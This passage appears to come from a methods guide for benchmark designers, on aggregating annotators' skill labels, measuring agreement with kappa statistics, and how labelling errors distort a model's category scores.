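The tie also depends on the category scheme. If the designer had merged hypothetical with causal, as the pilot in the last section suggested, the leaking tank question would be labelled causal by four votes to three, and the ice cream ban question by five to two. Two similar categories can split the votes of people who essentially agree and let a third category win.

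Follette and colleagues used a rule like the one in the last column of the table, which allows an item to have several labels. They encouraged their 15 experts to choose every skill that applied to a question, and assigned a skill to the question if at least seven experts chose it. This fixed threshold is just under half, so a skill did not need a majority. Requiring seven votes instead of eight lets through more skills that most experts would not choose. If 40% of all such experts would connect a skill with a question, the skill gets at least seven of 15 votes in 39% of cases, but at least eight in only 21%. The lower threshold also misses fewer skills that most experts would choose. A skill that 60% of experts would choose passes 90% of the time with a threshold of seven and 79% with a threshold of eight.

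Under this rule, the 25 questions received 72 skill assignments, almost three each. Arithmetic applied to 21 questions and table reading to only three. Follette and colleagues merged probability with statistics because so few questions qualified for it. A single label per question would have hidden most of this overlap, but arithmetic applies to so many questions that it hardly distinguishes one part of the test from another.

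In *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, three markers voted yes or no on each skill tag separately. An odd number of yes-or-no votes can't tie, but an item can still end up with no tag if each marker chooses a different one.

Several other projects show how much the agreement threshold matters, although their annotators voted on answers or item validity rather than skills. For *MotiveBench*, at least three of five annotators agreed on 98.17% of questions, but at least four agreed on only 82.50%. Raising the threshold from three votes to four would exclude another 94 out of 600 questions.

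Chung and colleagues collected three human judgements on each of 249 questions and accepted an answer if at least two people had chosen it as the single right one. That gave a majority answer for 219 questions, 211 of them unanimous, and all 219 matched the benchmark's own answers. They kept the other 30 questions on record without assigning an answer. A model had earlier answered all 249 questions correctly, which probably makes them easier than average and the perfect match a little less impressive.

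Sovrano, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Is General-Purpose AI Reasoning Sensitive to Data-Induced Cognitive Biases?*, had three computer scientists check generated software engineering problems with true-or-false judgements. The average pass rate was 0.954 by majority vote and 0.877 when all three experts had to approve. The difference between those rates is the share of items that exactly one expert rejected. When the experts judged whether two versions of a problem described the same task, one expert rejected about 9% of items, and two or three rejected under 1%. The single rejections look like stray individual judgements, which a majority vote handles well. When the experts judged whether a text reconstructed from a logic program still matched the original, one expert rejected about 12% of items, and two or three rejected another 12%. Many of those items probably had real faults.

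### Ordered labels and unequal annotators

If annotators have ranked their labels, counting only first choices ignores the rest of each ranking. Boratko and colleagues combined their annotators' rankings with the Kemeny rule. For every possible ranking, the rule counts the pairs of labels that each annotator put in the opposite order, and it selects the ranking with the lowest total.

Suppose the seven annotators had ranked three labels for the leaking tank:

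- Three people: numerical, causal, hypothetical
- Three people: causal, hypothetical, numerical
- One person: hypothetical, causal, numerical

Causal and numerical tie with three first choices each. But four of the seven people place causal above numerical, six place causal above hypothetical, and four place hypothetical above numerical. The ranking "causal, hypothetical, numerical" therefore conflicts with 3 + 1 + 3 = 7 pairwise judgements. The ranking "numerical, causal, hypothetical" conflicts with nine, and every other ranking conflicts with at least eight. Causal comes first because the person who ranked hypothetical first preferred causal to numerical.

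The Kemeny rule gives the most probable true order if annotators swap pairs of labels at random, all at the same rate. If most annotators make the same swap for the same reason, that assumption fails and the combined order contains the swap too. The ARC annotators gave an average of only 1.7 of the nine reasoning labels, so whoever applies the rule must also decide where to rank the omitted ones. The rule can also produce ties, and a few ARC questions seem to have ended with tied top labels.

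All these rules give annotators equal weight, although some are more accurate than others. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates each annotator's accuracy from the votes alone. It starts with provisional labels, usually from a plurality vote. It calculates how often each annotator chose each label for items in each provisional category, then uses those rates to recalculate the probability of each label for each item. These probabilities give better estimates of the annotators' rates, so the method repeats both steps until the results stop changing.

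In an example with two equally common categories, causal and numerical, a causal vote from an annotator who is right 90% of the time gives odds of 9 to 1 in favour of causal. If two annotators who are each right 60% of the time vote numerical, each vote divides those odds by 1.5. That leaves odds of 9 ÷ 2.25 = 4 to 1, so causal has a probability of 80% despite losing the vote two to one. The method can also detect that an annotator labels nearly every question multihop and give that annotator's multihop votes little weight.

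Dawid and Skene's method assumes that annotators make errors independently. Three annotators might label 100 items, with all three right on 80 and the same two sharing a misreading on the other 20, which the third gets right. A majority vote would be right on 80 items. Measured against that vote, the two who share the misreading would appear 100% accurate and the third 80%, when in fact the third is 100% accurate and the other two are 80% accurate. The method would then give the most weight to the two less accurate annotators. Something like this may have happened with Kohli's nine language models. On one dataset the method was right on 70.7% of items, compared with 72.0% for a simple vote, though on another it did slightly better, with 89.5% against 88.7%.

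### Adjudication

*Adjudication* settles a disputed label by discussion or by another judge. For *ARK* (2026), a benchmark of searching with text and images, six annotators with doctoral training independently labelled the reasoning skills each query needs, and a panel decided the cases where they disagreed. In *LSR-Ben*, annotators who disagreed read one another's objections and could then change their labels. Only labels with a majority were kept. For ADeLe, a set of rating scales described later, the designers held consensus meetings.

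In adjudication, unlike voting, annotators can consider each other's reasons. One person who notices that the painted cube requires picturing an arrangement can convince four who counted it as arithmetic. But the most senior or most confident person can also convince the others of something false. Designers can limit this risk by recording the independent votes first and having people write down their reasons before they talk. Measures of agreement should also use the votes from before the discussion.

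Disputed answers are worth examining individually because either the original answer or the majority vote can be wrong, as checks of two benchmarks show. For *AgentVidBench* (2026), a set of 100 questions about videos with 26 answer options each, two reviewers solved every question without seeing the author's answer. They flagged 22 questions, and the follow-up led to seven corrected answers, one replaced question and 23 clearer wordings. In a sample of 200 *RECON* questions, the majority of three annotators contradicted the official answer on eight and was unsure on 19 more. Adjudicators reviewed all 27 and found no official answer wrong, so the majority was apparently mistaken on those eight. The disputes clustered in the questions that combine the most reasoning, including ones about facts that later information cancels.

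Adjudication only covers items that annotators disagreed on, so it misses any misreading they all share. It makes sense to send the adjudicator some unanimous items too, unmarked and mixed in with the disputed ones.

### Language models as annotators

Language models can label thousands of items quickly and cheaply, so some designers use them for the first round and have people settle only the disagreements. In *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, Balog and Bakken (2026) sorted 750 Norwegian reading questions for primary-school pupils into three categories: locating information, interpreting and connecting it, and reflecting on and evaluating the text. They gave three models from different developers the same definitions and tips. One tip was that a question belongs to the first category if the pupil can put a finger on the answer. All three models agreed on 667 questions, and Balog and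 Bakken accepted those labels provisionally. An expert in writing reading questions decided the other 83.

The expert also checked 18 of the 667 questions on which the models agreed, and matched them every time. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because a 95% Wilson interval for no errors in 18 still allows an error rate of up to 18%, or well over 100 of the 667. Lowering that limit to 5% would take 73 checks without an error. The final categories are also very unequal, with 668, 66 and 16 questions. Labeling every question "locate" would be right 89% of the time, and a random sample of 18 may contain hardly any questions from the two small categories. Sampling each category separately would have been a better use of the expert's time.

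Unanimity among models is weaker evidence than unanimity among people, because different models often make the same mistakes. Kohli tested this with nine models from seven developers on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The correct label for each pair was the one most of 100 human annotators had chosen. If the models had made their errors independently, a majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. It was right 72.0% of the time, practically the same as the best single model (71.8%). All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs, while independent errors would have produced less than one such pair. When all nine agreed on a label, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

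A formula from survey statistics converts this overlap into a number of effective votes:

effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of voters and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if all voters are wrong on the same items. Kohli measured an average correlation of 0.391, so nine models are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18 independent votes. Adding more models with the same average correlation can't raise the total above 1 ÷ 0.391, or about 2.6. Samples of ten human labels per item were equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes across three datasets, so people's errors are also correlated, but considerably less.

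Choosing models from different companies didn't help much, since the three most correlated pairs each combined models from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. Some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences, because the models were judged against the majority human label, but ambiguity can't explain all of them. On items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models were still worth only 2.67 independent votes. The panel included models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the exact figures may well differ for the models of late 2026. Designers can measure the correlation in their own panel if they have reliable human labels for a few hundred items.

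Running one model several times supplies even less independent evidence, because each run draws a label from the same probabilities. If a model labels the leaking tank question numerical with a probability of 80%, five runs will produce a numerical majority 94% of the time, whatever the right label is. More runs give a better estimate of which label the model tends to give and how consistently it gives it, but they don't show whether that label is right.

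Sharma, Agarwal and Sirts (2025), in *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions*, show that a model's labels can be stable across runs and still be wrong. They had GPT-4 label patterns of biased thinking in messages that people had written to therapists, ran it five times on each message, and kept the labels that appeared in at least four runs. The runs agreed well, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. Three psychology experts then compared GPT-4's labels with earlier human labels on 101 messages where the two differed, without knowing which labels came from GPT-4. Their preferences split almost evenly between the two sets, and they agreed poorly with each other (kappa 0.20). One message came from a mother whose five-year-old daughter was hearing voices. GPT-4 found "personalization", or taking undue blame, in all five runs, while the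 related model GPT-4o, at the same settings, found no distortion in any of its five, so at least one of the models was wrong every time.

As an automatic filter, Sovrano and colleagues had one model judge each pair of problems three times. They required 80% agreement, which with three runs means all three had to agree. This removes judgements that the model can't repeat but not mistakes it makes consistently, so most of the evidence that the problems are sound comes from the human checks described above.

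Repeated runs of one model help a designer decide which items need human review. An item whose label changes from run to run probably lies near a boundary between categories or needs several skills, and should go to a person. If five runs of the same model agree, they should count as one vote.

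## Measuring agreement and deciding how much is enough

A vote gives most items a label even when the annotators barely agreed. Readers of the category scores need to know how much the annotators agreed, so designers publish a measure of agreement alongside the labels. The simplest is *percentage agreement*, which can mean either the share of items on which all annotators chose the same label (unanimous agreement) or the share of annotator pairs who chose the same label, averaged over the items (pairwise agreement).

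The share of items with a unanimous vote can be very different from the share of pairs of votes that match. In the last section's example, seven annotators voted on five items. They were unanimous on one item (20%), but 53% of the pairs matched. Unanimity also gets rarer as the number of annotators grows, so a study with seven annotators will look worse than a study with three even if the people are equally consistent. Pairwise agreement doesn't fall just because there are more annotators.

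Designers who ask a third annotator only when the first two disagree should calculate agreement from the first two votes. In the earlier example with two categories and annotators who are right 70% of the time, the first two agree on 58% of items. If the third votes are included, pairwise agreement appears to rise to 72%, because the third vote on each disputed item always matches one of the first two, so one of that item's three pairs agrees.

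### Correcting for chance

Annotators also agree by luck. If two people each label 80% of the items causal without reading them, they will match on 68%. *Kappa* statistics correct for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The denominator is the largest possible improvement over chance agreement, so kappa is the share of that improvement the annotators achieved. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level, and negative if annotators agree less often than expected by chance.

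*Cohen's kappa*, from 1960, measures agreement between two annotators, corrected for chance. In the pilot table for the draft five-category scheme, two annotators agreed on 56 of 100 items. One labelled 26 items causal and the other 25, so if they had labelled at random at those rates, both would have chosen causal 0.26 × 0.25 = 6.5% of the time. Summing this product over all five categories gives a chance agreement of 20.9%, so kappa is (0.56 − 0.209) ÷ (1 − 0.209) = 0.44.

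*Fleiss' kappa*, from 1971, handles any fixed number of annotators per item, and they don't have to be the same people each time. Moons and Vandervieren (2023), in *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one-or-more (hierarchical) nominal categories*, derive it by counting pairs. If x of the n annotators chose a label, they form x(x − 1) ÷ 2 matching pairs, out of n(n − 1) ÷ 2 pairs in all. Seven annotators make 21 pairs, and the votes from the last section give:

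| Item | Causal | Spatial | Numerical | Hypothetical | Matching pairs | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, pale plant | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 21 | 1.00 |
| 2, wet road | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 15 | 0.71 |
| 7, painted cube | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 9 | 0.43 |
| 3, ice cream ban | 3 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0.24 |
| 4, leaking tank | 3 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 0.29 |
| All items | 19 | 5 | 8 | 3 | 56 of 105 | 0.53 |

Fleiss estimated chance agreement by pooling everyone's votes. Here 19 of the 35 votes are causal, 5 spatial, 8 numerical and 3 hypothetical. Two votes drawn at random from that pool match with probability (19/35)² + (5/35)² + (8/35)² + (3/35)² = 0.375. Kappa is therefore (0.533 − 0.375) ÷ (1 − 0.375) = 0.25.

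*Krippendorff's alpha* is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For unordered labels it is almost the same as Fleiss' kappa, apart from a correction for small samples. It is 0.28 on the five items, and with hundreds of votes the difference becomes negligible. Its main advantages are that it can handle missing votes and, on ordered scales, can treat some disagreements as smaller than others. In *BenchBrowser*, three annotators judged whether each test question was relevant, partially relevant or irrelevant to a stated use. Fleiss' kappa was between 0.10 and 0.29, but most of the disagreements were between "relevant" and "partially relevant". Fleiss' kappa counts these as heavily as disagreements between "relevant" and "irrelevant", while alpha can give them less weight.

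### The ARC votes, recalculated

For their 192 ARC questions, Boratko and colleagues calculated Fleiss' kappa from each annotator's first label, because the statistic allows only one label per person for each question. All annotators agreed on the first knowledge label for 64 questions and on the first reasoning label for 27. A majority agreed on the first reasoning label for 138 questions, and the other 54 had no majority. The published kappas are 0.342 for knowledge and −0.683 for reasoning. They concluded that people can label knowledge types reliably, but that agreement on reasoning types was no better than chance.

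Both figures can be checked using the vote counts in the same paper. For each label, the paper gives the number of questions on which at least one annotator put it first, the number on which a majority did, and the number on which everyone did. The recalculation assumes that each question had three annotators and that the majority counts include the unanimous cases. A question is then counted once if one annotator put the label first, twice if two did, and three times if all three did, so the three counts add up to the label's total first-place votes.

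For knowledge labels, the sum is 354 + 158 + 64 = 576, exactly three votes for each of 192 questions, which supports the assumptions. The 64 unanimous questions count fully towards pairwise agreement, and the 94 two-to-one splits count one third each, so observed agreement is 0.497. The label totals give a chance agreement of 0.235, so kappa is 0.342, which matches the published value.

The votes for reasoning labels sum to 579, three more than 192 questions would give, so the table either contains a small error or covers 193 questions. With 193 questions, the 27 unanimous questions and 111 two-to-one splits give an observed agreement of 0.332. Chance agreement is 0.151, so kappa is about 0.21. Using 192 questions barely changes kappa.

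The published Fleiss' kappa of −0.683 can't be right, because kappa never goes below −0.5 with three annotators, and the lower limit is closer to zero with more. To get −0.683 from an observed agreement of 0.33, chance agreement would have to be 0.60, four times the value calculated from the label counts. The annotators did agree on reasoning more often than chance, but only slightly.

The same counts also give a kappa for each label. This kappa treats the label as a yes-or-no choice, so two annotators agree if both put it first or neither did.

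| First reasoning label | At least one annotator | At least two | All three | Recalculated kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebraic | 15 | 8 | 3 | 0.52 |
| Analogy | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.49 |
| Linguistic matching | 66 | 31 | 8 | 0.33 |
| Hypothetical | 62 | 21 | 6 | 0.26 |
| Comparison | 46 | 13 | 3 | 0.22 |
| Question logic | 78 | 33 | 2 | 0.16 |
| Causal / explanation | 80 | 22 | 4 | 0.12 |
| Physical model | 18 | 3 | 0 | 0.11 |
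| Multihop | 45 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |

Annotators agreed most on algebraic questions, probably because a calculation is easy to recognise. Analogy received too few votes for a firm conclusion. Agreement on multihop was practically at chance level, and on causal / explanation it was not much better, although annotators could test for both by counting facts. As with the redwood question, they may have started from different facts, so even a definition that is easy to apply can give different results. The rule that other labels take precedence over multihop may also have lowered multihop's kappa, because annotators who saw several facts in a question could still put different labels first.

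Boratko and colleagues suggest that annotators may have chosen similar labels but ranked them differently. Their evidence is mixed. Annotators' rankings were further from the combined ranking for reasoning than for knowledge (an average score of 6.57 swapped pairs against 2.57), but there are also more pairs to swap among nine reasoning labels than among seven knowledge labels.

Kraemer's 1980 method, which Moons and Vandervieren describe, would have tested this directly. It gives each annotator's first label rank 1, the second rank 2, and every unlisted label the average of the remaining ranks. It then correlates the annotators' rankings and corrects the average correlation for chance. Suppose one annotator labels the leaking tank "hypothetical, algebraic" and another "algebraic, hypothetical". With nine possible labels, their rankings correlate at 0.97. If each had written only their first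 label, the correlation would be −0.13. Comparing only first labels would count both cases as complete disagreement.

For labels without an order, the same paper describes a simpler measure, which divides the number of labels two annotators share by the number that at least one of them chose. If one annotator labels the tank "causal, numerical" and another labels it "numerical", their agreement is 1/2. A designer can average this over pairs of annotators and correct it for chance in the usual way.

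### Broad and narrow categories

One set of labels on the ARC questions shows how much narrower categories can lower agreement. Xu, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-class Hierarchical Question Classification for Multiple Choice Science Exams*, sorted all 7,787 questions by topic, using 462 labels in a hierarchy with six levels. A question could be under "matter", then "changes of state", then "boiling". Two annotators each labelled the whole set, with up to two labels per question, and disagreed at least partly on 3,441 questions, or 44.2%. Xu and colleagues then cut the same labels off at each level and recalculated Cohen's kappa:

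| Level | Categories in use | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (broadest) | 9 | 0.85 |
| 2 | 88 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 243 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 335 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 379 | 0.58 |
| 6 (narrowest) | 406 | 0.58 |

Agreement falls quickly at first and then levels off. A designer could report scores for the nine broad topics with some confidence and still keep the narrow labels for finding individual questions.

Some of the disagreements were fairly mild. In 18% of them, the question needed two labels and each annotator had given a different one. In another 12%, one annotator had stopped at a broader level than the other. The annotators discussed every disputed question, and Xu and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the final labels are right. They base this on 50 questions that a trained classifier had labelled differently from the annotators, where about 10% of the annotators' labels looked wrong. The classifier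 learned from labels by the same annotators, so it may have repeated their consistent mistakes, which this check would miss.

Annotators agreed far more when sorting ARC questions into nine broad topics (kappa 0.85) than when assigning nine reasoning labels (kappa about 0.21). The two studies used different annotators and procedures, and the reasoning study used a small sample of the harder questions, but a difference this large suggests that reasoning is much harder to label than subject matter.

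The number of categories matters less than which categories annotators confuse. In the pilot table, merging causal with hypothetical raises both agreement and kappa, with kappa going from 0.44 to 0.59, because annotators often confused the two. Merging hypothetical with spatial, which they never confused, leaves agreement at 56% and lowers kappa to 0.39, because chance agreement rises. With a single category, observed and chance agreement are both 100%, so kappa is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Kappa is therefore a better guide than percentage agreement for deciding whether to merge categories.

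### Rare and common categories

Kappa also depends on how common a category is. Suppose annotators decide whether each item is causal, and each independently gets 90% of both causal and other items right. Any two of them agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of items, however many items are causal. Kappa is very different, though, for common and rare categories:

| | Half the items are causal | 5% of the items are causal |
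|---|---|---|
| Pairwise agreement | 82% | 82% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 76% |
| Kappa | 0.64 | 0.25 |
| Share of one annotator's causal labels that are right | 90% | 32% |

Statisticians call this the *prevalence paradox* and disagree about whether it is a flaw. According to Moons and Vandervieren, Gwet objects that the formula estimates chance agreement as if annotators had assigned every label at random, an assumption nobody believes. Kraemer and colleagues reply that it really is hard to measure anything reliably when nearly all cases are alike.

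For category scores, Kraemer's side has the better argument, as the last row of the table shows. When only 5% of items are causal, even careful annotators put more wrong items than right ones in the category, so a model's "causal" score would mostly measure something else. This problem shows up in the low kappa but not in the 82% agreement. A majority vote of three would raise the share of causal labels that are correct from 32% to 65%, which is still poor.

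The effect appears in data from *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), for which three people classified 536 failures by teams of AI agents. The annotators marked every category that applied and chose one as primary.

| Judgement | Pairwise agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Primary category | 89.9% | 0.622 |
| Broke a constraint of the task | 93.9% | 0.696 |
| Repeated itself or stalled | 79.2% | 0.374 |
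| Left a runtime problem unresolved | 86.2% | 0.718 |
| Plan, action and outcome did not match | 88.4% | 0.688 |
| Exact set of categories | 64.7% | 0.574 |

Annotators agreed more often about broken constraints than about unresolved runtime problems, but kappa was slightly lower for broken constraints. In the final labels, 82% of failures had broken constraints and 54% had unresolved runtime problems, so annotators would agree more often by chance about broken constraints.

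One of the published figures for the primary category is probably wrong, although together they look like an even stronger example. Agreement of 89.9% with a kappa of 0.622 implies chance agreement of 73%, which would require one category to get about 85% of the votes. In the final labels, the largest primary category has only 38% of the failures. A fourth person decided those labels but kept at least one annotator's complete answer in 436 of the 536 cases, so the original votes can't have been that lopsided.

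Designers should report kappa for each category, with the number of votes behind it, because an overall figure can hide low agreement on one category, such as "repeated itself or stalled" in this study. Its kappa has a 95% interval of 0.306 to 0.440, well below the intervals for the other three categories, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Of the 123 labels the fourth person added that no annotator had marked, 86 were for this category. Luan and colleagues traced the problem to the difficulty of telling repetition from a reasonable retry, and they specify that a single justified retry doesn't count. Publishing the vote counts lets readers check the arithmetic, as they can with the ARC labels.

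A rare category can still have a high kappa if its definition is clear. Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026), in *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, had three language models examine 249 failed attempts at engineering code and classify what was wrong with each coding agent's own testing. "Ineffective test assertions" made up 3.1% of judgements and had a kappa of 0.551, although the judges must have agreed about 97% of the time. "Unverified post-test modification" was almost as rare, at 4.7%, but had a kappa of 0.880. The second label only requires a judge to check whether the agent changed its code after the last test, while deciding whether a test is effective is more subjective. Models tend to make the same mistakes, so these kappas may overstate how reliable the labels are.

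### Conventional cut-offs

Researchers often judge a kappa against a published scale. The best-known scale is from Landis and Koch in 1977. *Implications of Inter-Rater Agreement on a Student Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2010) lists it next to a stricter one from Greve and Wentura, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives cut-offs now common in AI research. Social scientists who use Krippendorff's alpha usually want at least 0.8, accept 0.667 for tentative conclusions, and discard anything lower. The table applies these scales, and the 0.2 that Boratko and colleagues call the usual sign of "good agreement", to the ARC reasoning labels and the narrowest topic labels:

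| Scale | Kappa of 0.21 (ARC reasoning) | Kappa of 0.58 (narrowest topics) |
|---|---|---|
| Boratko and colleagues | good | good |
| Landis and Koch | fair | moderate |
| Greve and Wentura | not to be taken too seriously | acceptable |
| *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* | below acceptable (0.6) | below acceptable (0.6) |
| Convention for alpha | discard | discard |

Agreement on the ARC reasoning labels would just reach "good" on the scale that Boratko and colleagues used, even though 54 questions had no majority label.

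None of these cut-offs follows from theory. Landis and Koch gave no evidence for their bands, and the same annotators can score 0.64 or 0.25 depending only on how common the category is. *The Quick Red Fox gets the best Data Driven Classroom Interviews* (2025), a manual for classroom research, notes that recommended minimums range from 0.4 to 0.8. It suggests the stricter end where definitions leave little room for judgement and mistakes could do serious harm. This is sensible because the agreement a designer needs depends on how the labels will be used. For category scores, the designer can work out what effect wrong labels have.

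### How mislabelling shrinks a gap

Suppose a benchmark has causal items and other items, and a model's true accuracy is 60% on causal items and 90% on the others. The labels are imperfect: 20% of the items labelled causal are really other items, and 10% of the items labelled other are really causal. If the mislabelled items are typical of the group they really belong to, the observed scores are:

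- Causal: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 90% = 66%
- Other: 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 60% = 87%

The gap has shrunk from 30 points to 21. In general, if a and b are the true accuracies, and e and f are the shares of wrongly included items in each category, the observed scores are (1 − e)a + eb and (1 − f)b + fa. Subtracting one from the other gives:

observed gap = true gap × (1 − e − f)

Here that is 30 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.1) = 21. The gap disappears if e and f add up to 1, and reverses if they add up to more.

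The formula can also be used to estimate the true gap from the measured one. The hypothetical model in the first section correctly answers 70% of the items labelled causal and 90% of the rest, a gap of 20 points. If 30% of the causal labels and 10% of the other labels were wrong, the true gap would be 20 ÷ 0.6 = 33 points, with true scores of 60% and 93%. Random labelling errors therefore tend to make a model's abilities look more even than they are.

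With three or more categories, mislabelling can also change which one looks weakest. Suppose a model's true scores are 60% on causal, 70% on spatial and 90% on numerical items. If the spatial labels are all correct but 40% of the items labelled causal are really numerical, the causal score rises to 72% and spatial looks weakest.

The formula assumes that mislabelled items are typical of their true category, but often they aren't. Annotators are most likely to disagree about items that need two skills, and those may be harder than average. If hard numerical items get a causal label, the causal score can fall instead of rising, and the gap can look larger than it is.

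Kappa can give a rough idea of how much of a gap survives. For one category against the rest, if annotators make independent errors at the same rates, kappa equals:

(1 − e − f) × (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

Here e and f describe one annotator's labels. The hit rate is the share of causal items the annotator labels causal, and the false-alarm rate is the share of other items labeled causal. In the example with 90% accuracy, the second factor is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. When half the items are causal, 80% of the gap remains and kappa is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. When 5% are causal, about 32% of the gap remains and kappa is 0.25, so a true gap of 30 points would appear as about 9 points.

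The second factor can't be more than 1, so the share of the gap that remains is at least as large as kappa. A designer can use this to choose a minimum kappa. If a true gap of 20 points should appear as at least 15, three quarters of it must remain, so a kappa of 0.75 for that category is enough. A majority vote will usually preserve more of the gap than one annotator's labels do. But if annotators make the same errors, the remaining share can be smaller than kappa, because shared errors count as agreement.

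### Rescoring the model

Designers don't have to rely on kappa alone, because they can test directly whether a model's category scores depend on the disputed labels.

The quicker test is to recalculate the scores using only the items on which annotators were unanimous. If the causal score falls from 66% with all items to 61% with only the unanimous ones, mislabelled items probably made the weakness look smaller than it is. In the study of AI agent failures, the fourth person left 187 of 210 unanimous annotations unchanged (89%), but kept the majority's version in only 124 of 214 two-to-one splits (58%). These annotations covered the location of the failure as well as its category, and the fourth person could see the earlier answers, so may have been influenced by unanimity. Still, the difference suggests that unanimous labels are much more reliable.

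Unanimous items may also be easier or need fewer skills, so it helps to rescore several models on them alone. If all the models improve by about the same amount in one category, its unanimous items are probably easier. There may also be too few unanimous items to rescore. The ARC sample has only 27 questions with a unanimous first reasoning label, including two for question logic and none for multihop or physical model. A designer with so few items can't run this test for most categories, and shouldn't publish separate scores for them either.

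Resampling the votes keeps all the items. For each item, a program draws the same number of votes at random from the recorded ones, putting each vote back before drawing the next. It applies the voting rule to the new votes, recalculates every category score, and repeats the process a thousand times or more. With three annotators, an item with a two-to-one split changes its label in 26% of the repetitions, and a unanimous item never does. The designer can then report the range of scores and how often each category had the lowest score.

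For example, suppose that in the ten-item benchmark, votes for "hypothetical" count as causal, the votes on the five items above are as recorded, and annotators were unanimous on the other five. The leaking tank question is then causal by four votes to three, and Model B's weakest category is causal, at 50%. When we resample the votes, causal is the weakest category in about 70% of the draws and numerical is the weakest in most of the rest. A designer who reports that Model B is weakest at causal reasoning should also report the 70% figure.

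Neither test can reveal an error that all the annotators share, so a designer also needs evidence about what each question requires that doesn't come from the votes.

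## Checking that a question needs the skill on its label

Annotators usually label a question by imagining how they would solve it and naming the reasoning they would use. If they agree on the label, they imagined solving it the same way, but a model may solve it in a way none of them considered.

The ARC question about giant redwoods can be answered in one step with a fact about trees or in two with a fact about plants. It can also be answered without knowing what trees turn sunlight into. The options are that the trees change chemical energy to kinetic, solar to chemical, wind to heat, or mechanical to solar. Anyone who knows that trees live on sunlight can pick the second option because it is the only one that starts with solar energy.

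The label depends on what the solver knows, so Boratko and colleagues told annotators to assume "an ideal knowledge source" when they listed the knowledge a question needs. Taken literally, an ideal source would include a sentence about redwoods, and nearly every science question could be answered by matching it to a sentence in the source. It is safer to name a realistic solver, such as a pupil who has finished a particular science course. But a language model has read far more than any pupil, so a label chosen for the pupil may be wrong for the model.

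An item *requires* a skill, for a given kind of solver, if no solver of that kind can reliably answer it without the skill. Finding one who reliably answers without it is enough to show that the item doesn't require it. Even if every solver tested uses the skill, that doesn't prove the item requires it, because another solver may find a shortcut.

### Different reasons for the same answer

People who give the same answer often have different reasons. In *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied natural language inference, the task Kohli used to compare nine language models. The task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The people who judged the sentences also wrote explanations of their answers. A trained annotator sorted more than 3,300 of these explanations into eight types of reasoning, such as using the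 meanings of words, using background knowledge, or noticing that the first sentence doesn't mention something in the second.

In each of two datasets, Hong and colleagues compared explanations from four people who had judged the same items. When all four gave the same answer, pairs of explanations were of the same type 76% of the time in one dataset and 62% in the other. Some mismatches may be sorting errors, since a second annotator who re-sorted 200 explanations agreed well but not perfectly with the first (kappa about 0.8). The datasets also contain many items on which people disagree, so clearer questions would probably produce less varied explanations.

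The first sentence of one item says that an author began with hunches about what can go wrong in managing an agency, and with ideas about what evidence would support or contradict them. The second sentence says the hunches weren't realistic. Two people called this a contradiction. One reasoned that an author who gives evidence for hunches probably has realistic ones, and the other that nothing in the text called the hunches unrealistic. A third person gave much the same reason as the second person, but concluded that the second sentence could be true or false.

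People also differ in how much they habitually rely on background knowledge. On the same items, one person relied on it in 54% of explanations and another in 16%. If these two people were labelling required skills, they could disagree on many items without either misreading a definition.

Even experts don't always categorize problems the same way. In *Assessing Expertise in Quantum Mechanics using Categorization Task* (Lin and Singh, 2016), six physics professors grouped 20 quantum mechanics problems by how similar their solutions were. Professors in an earlier study had sorted introductory mechanics problems almost uniformly, by principles such as conservation of energy, but these six often chose different categories. Three of them then rated everyone's categories without knowing whose they were, and sometimes preferred another person's category to their own. For a problem about how the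 state of a hydrogen atom changes over time, they gave "time evolution of wave function" 6 points out of 6, "superposition" 5 and "hydrogen atom" 3. Some of the professors thought that knowledge in quantum mechanics has a more complex structure, which makes it harder for everyone to focus on the same aspect of a solution.

Even an introductory problem can have two correct labels. Mason and Singh (2016), in *Assessing Expertise in Introductory Physics Using Categorization Task*, discuss a 1981 study by Chi, Feltovich and Glaser that included problems solvable with either forces or energy. Chi and colleagues listed each of these under whichever method their expert found simplest or most elegant. Mason and Singh asked several professors, who did not agree that elegance should decide, and many of them thought any correct method showed equal expertise. Mason and Singh therefore accepted either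 category. If a benchmark labels such a problem "energy", a model that gets it wrong may have used forces and made a mistake.

### The dispute over reading tests

Language testers debated whether questions test the skills they are labelled with long before AI benchmarks existed. Many reading tests divide reading into subskills, such as finding a detail or inferring what the writer leaves unsaid, and assign each question to one of them. Alderson and Lukmani (1989), in *Cognition and reading*, examined whether teachers could tell which subskill a question tests. Shin (2002), reviewing the results in *Effects of Subskills and Text Types on Korean EFL Reading Scores*, reports that the teachers agreed relatively little about the subskills or about which questions demanded higher-level thinking. Shin also reports that students with weaker English did as well as stronger students on the questions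 that teachers had classed as higher-level.

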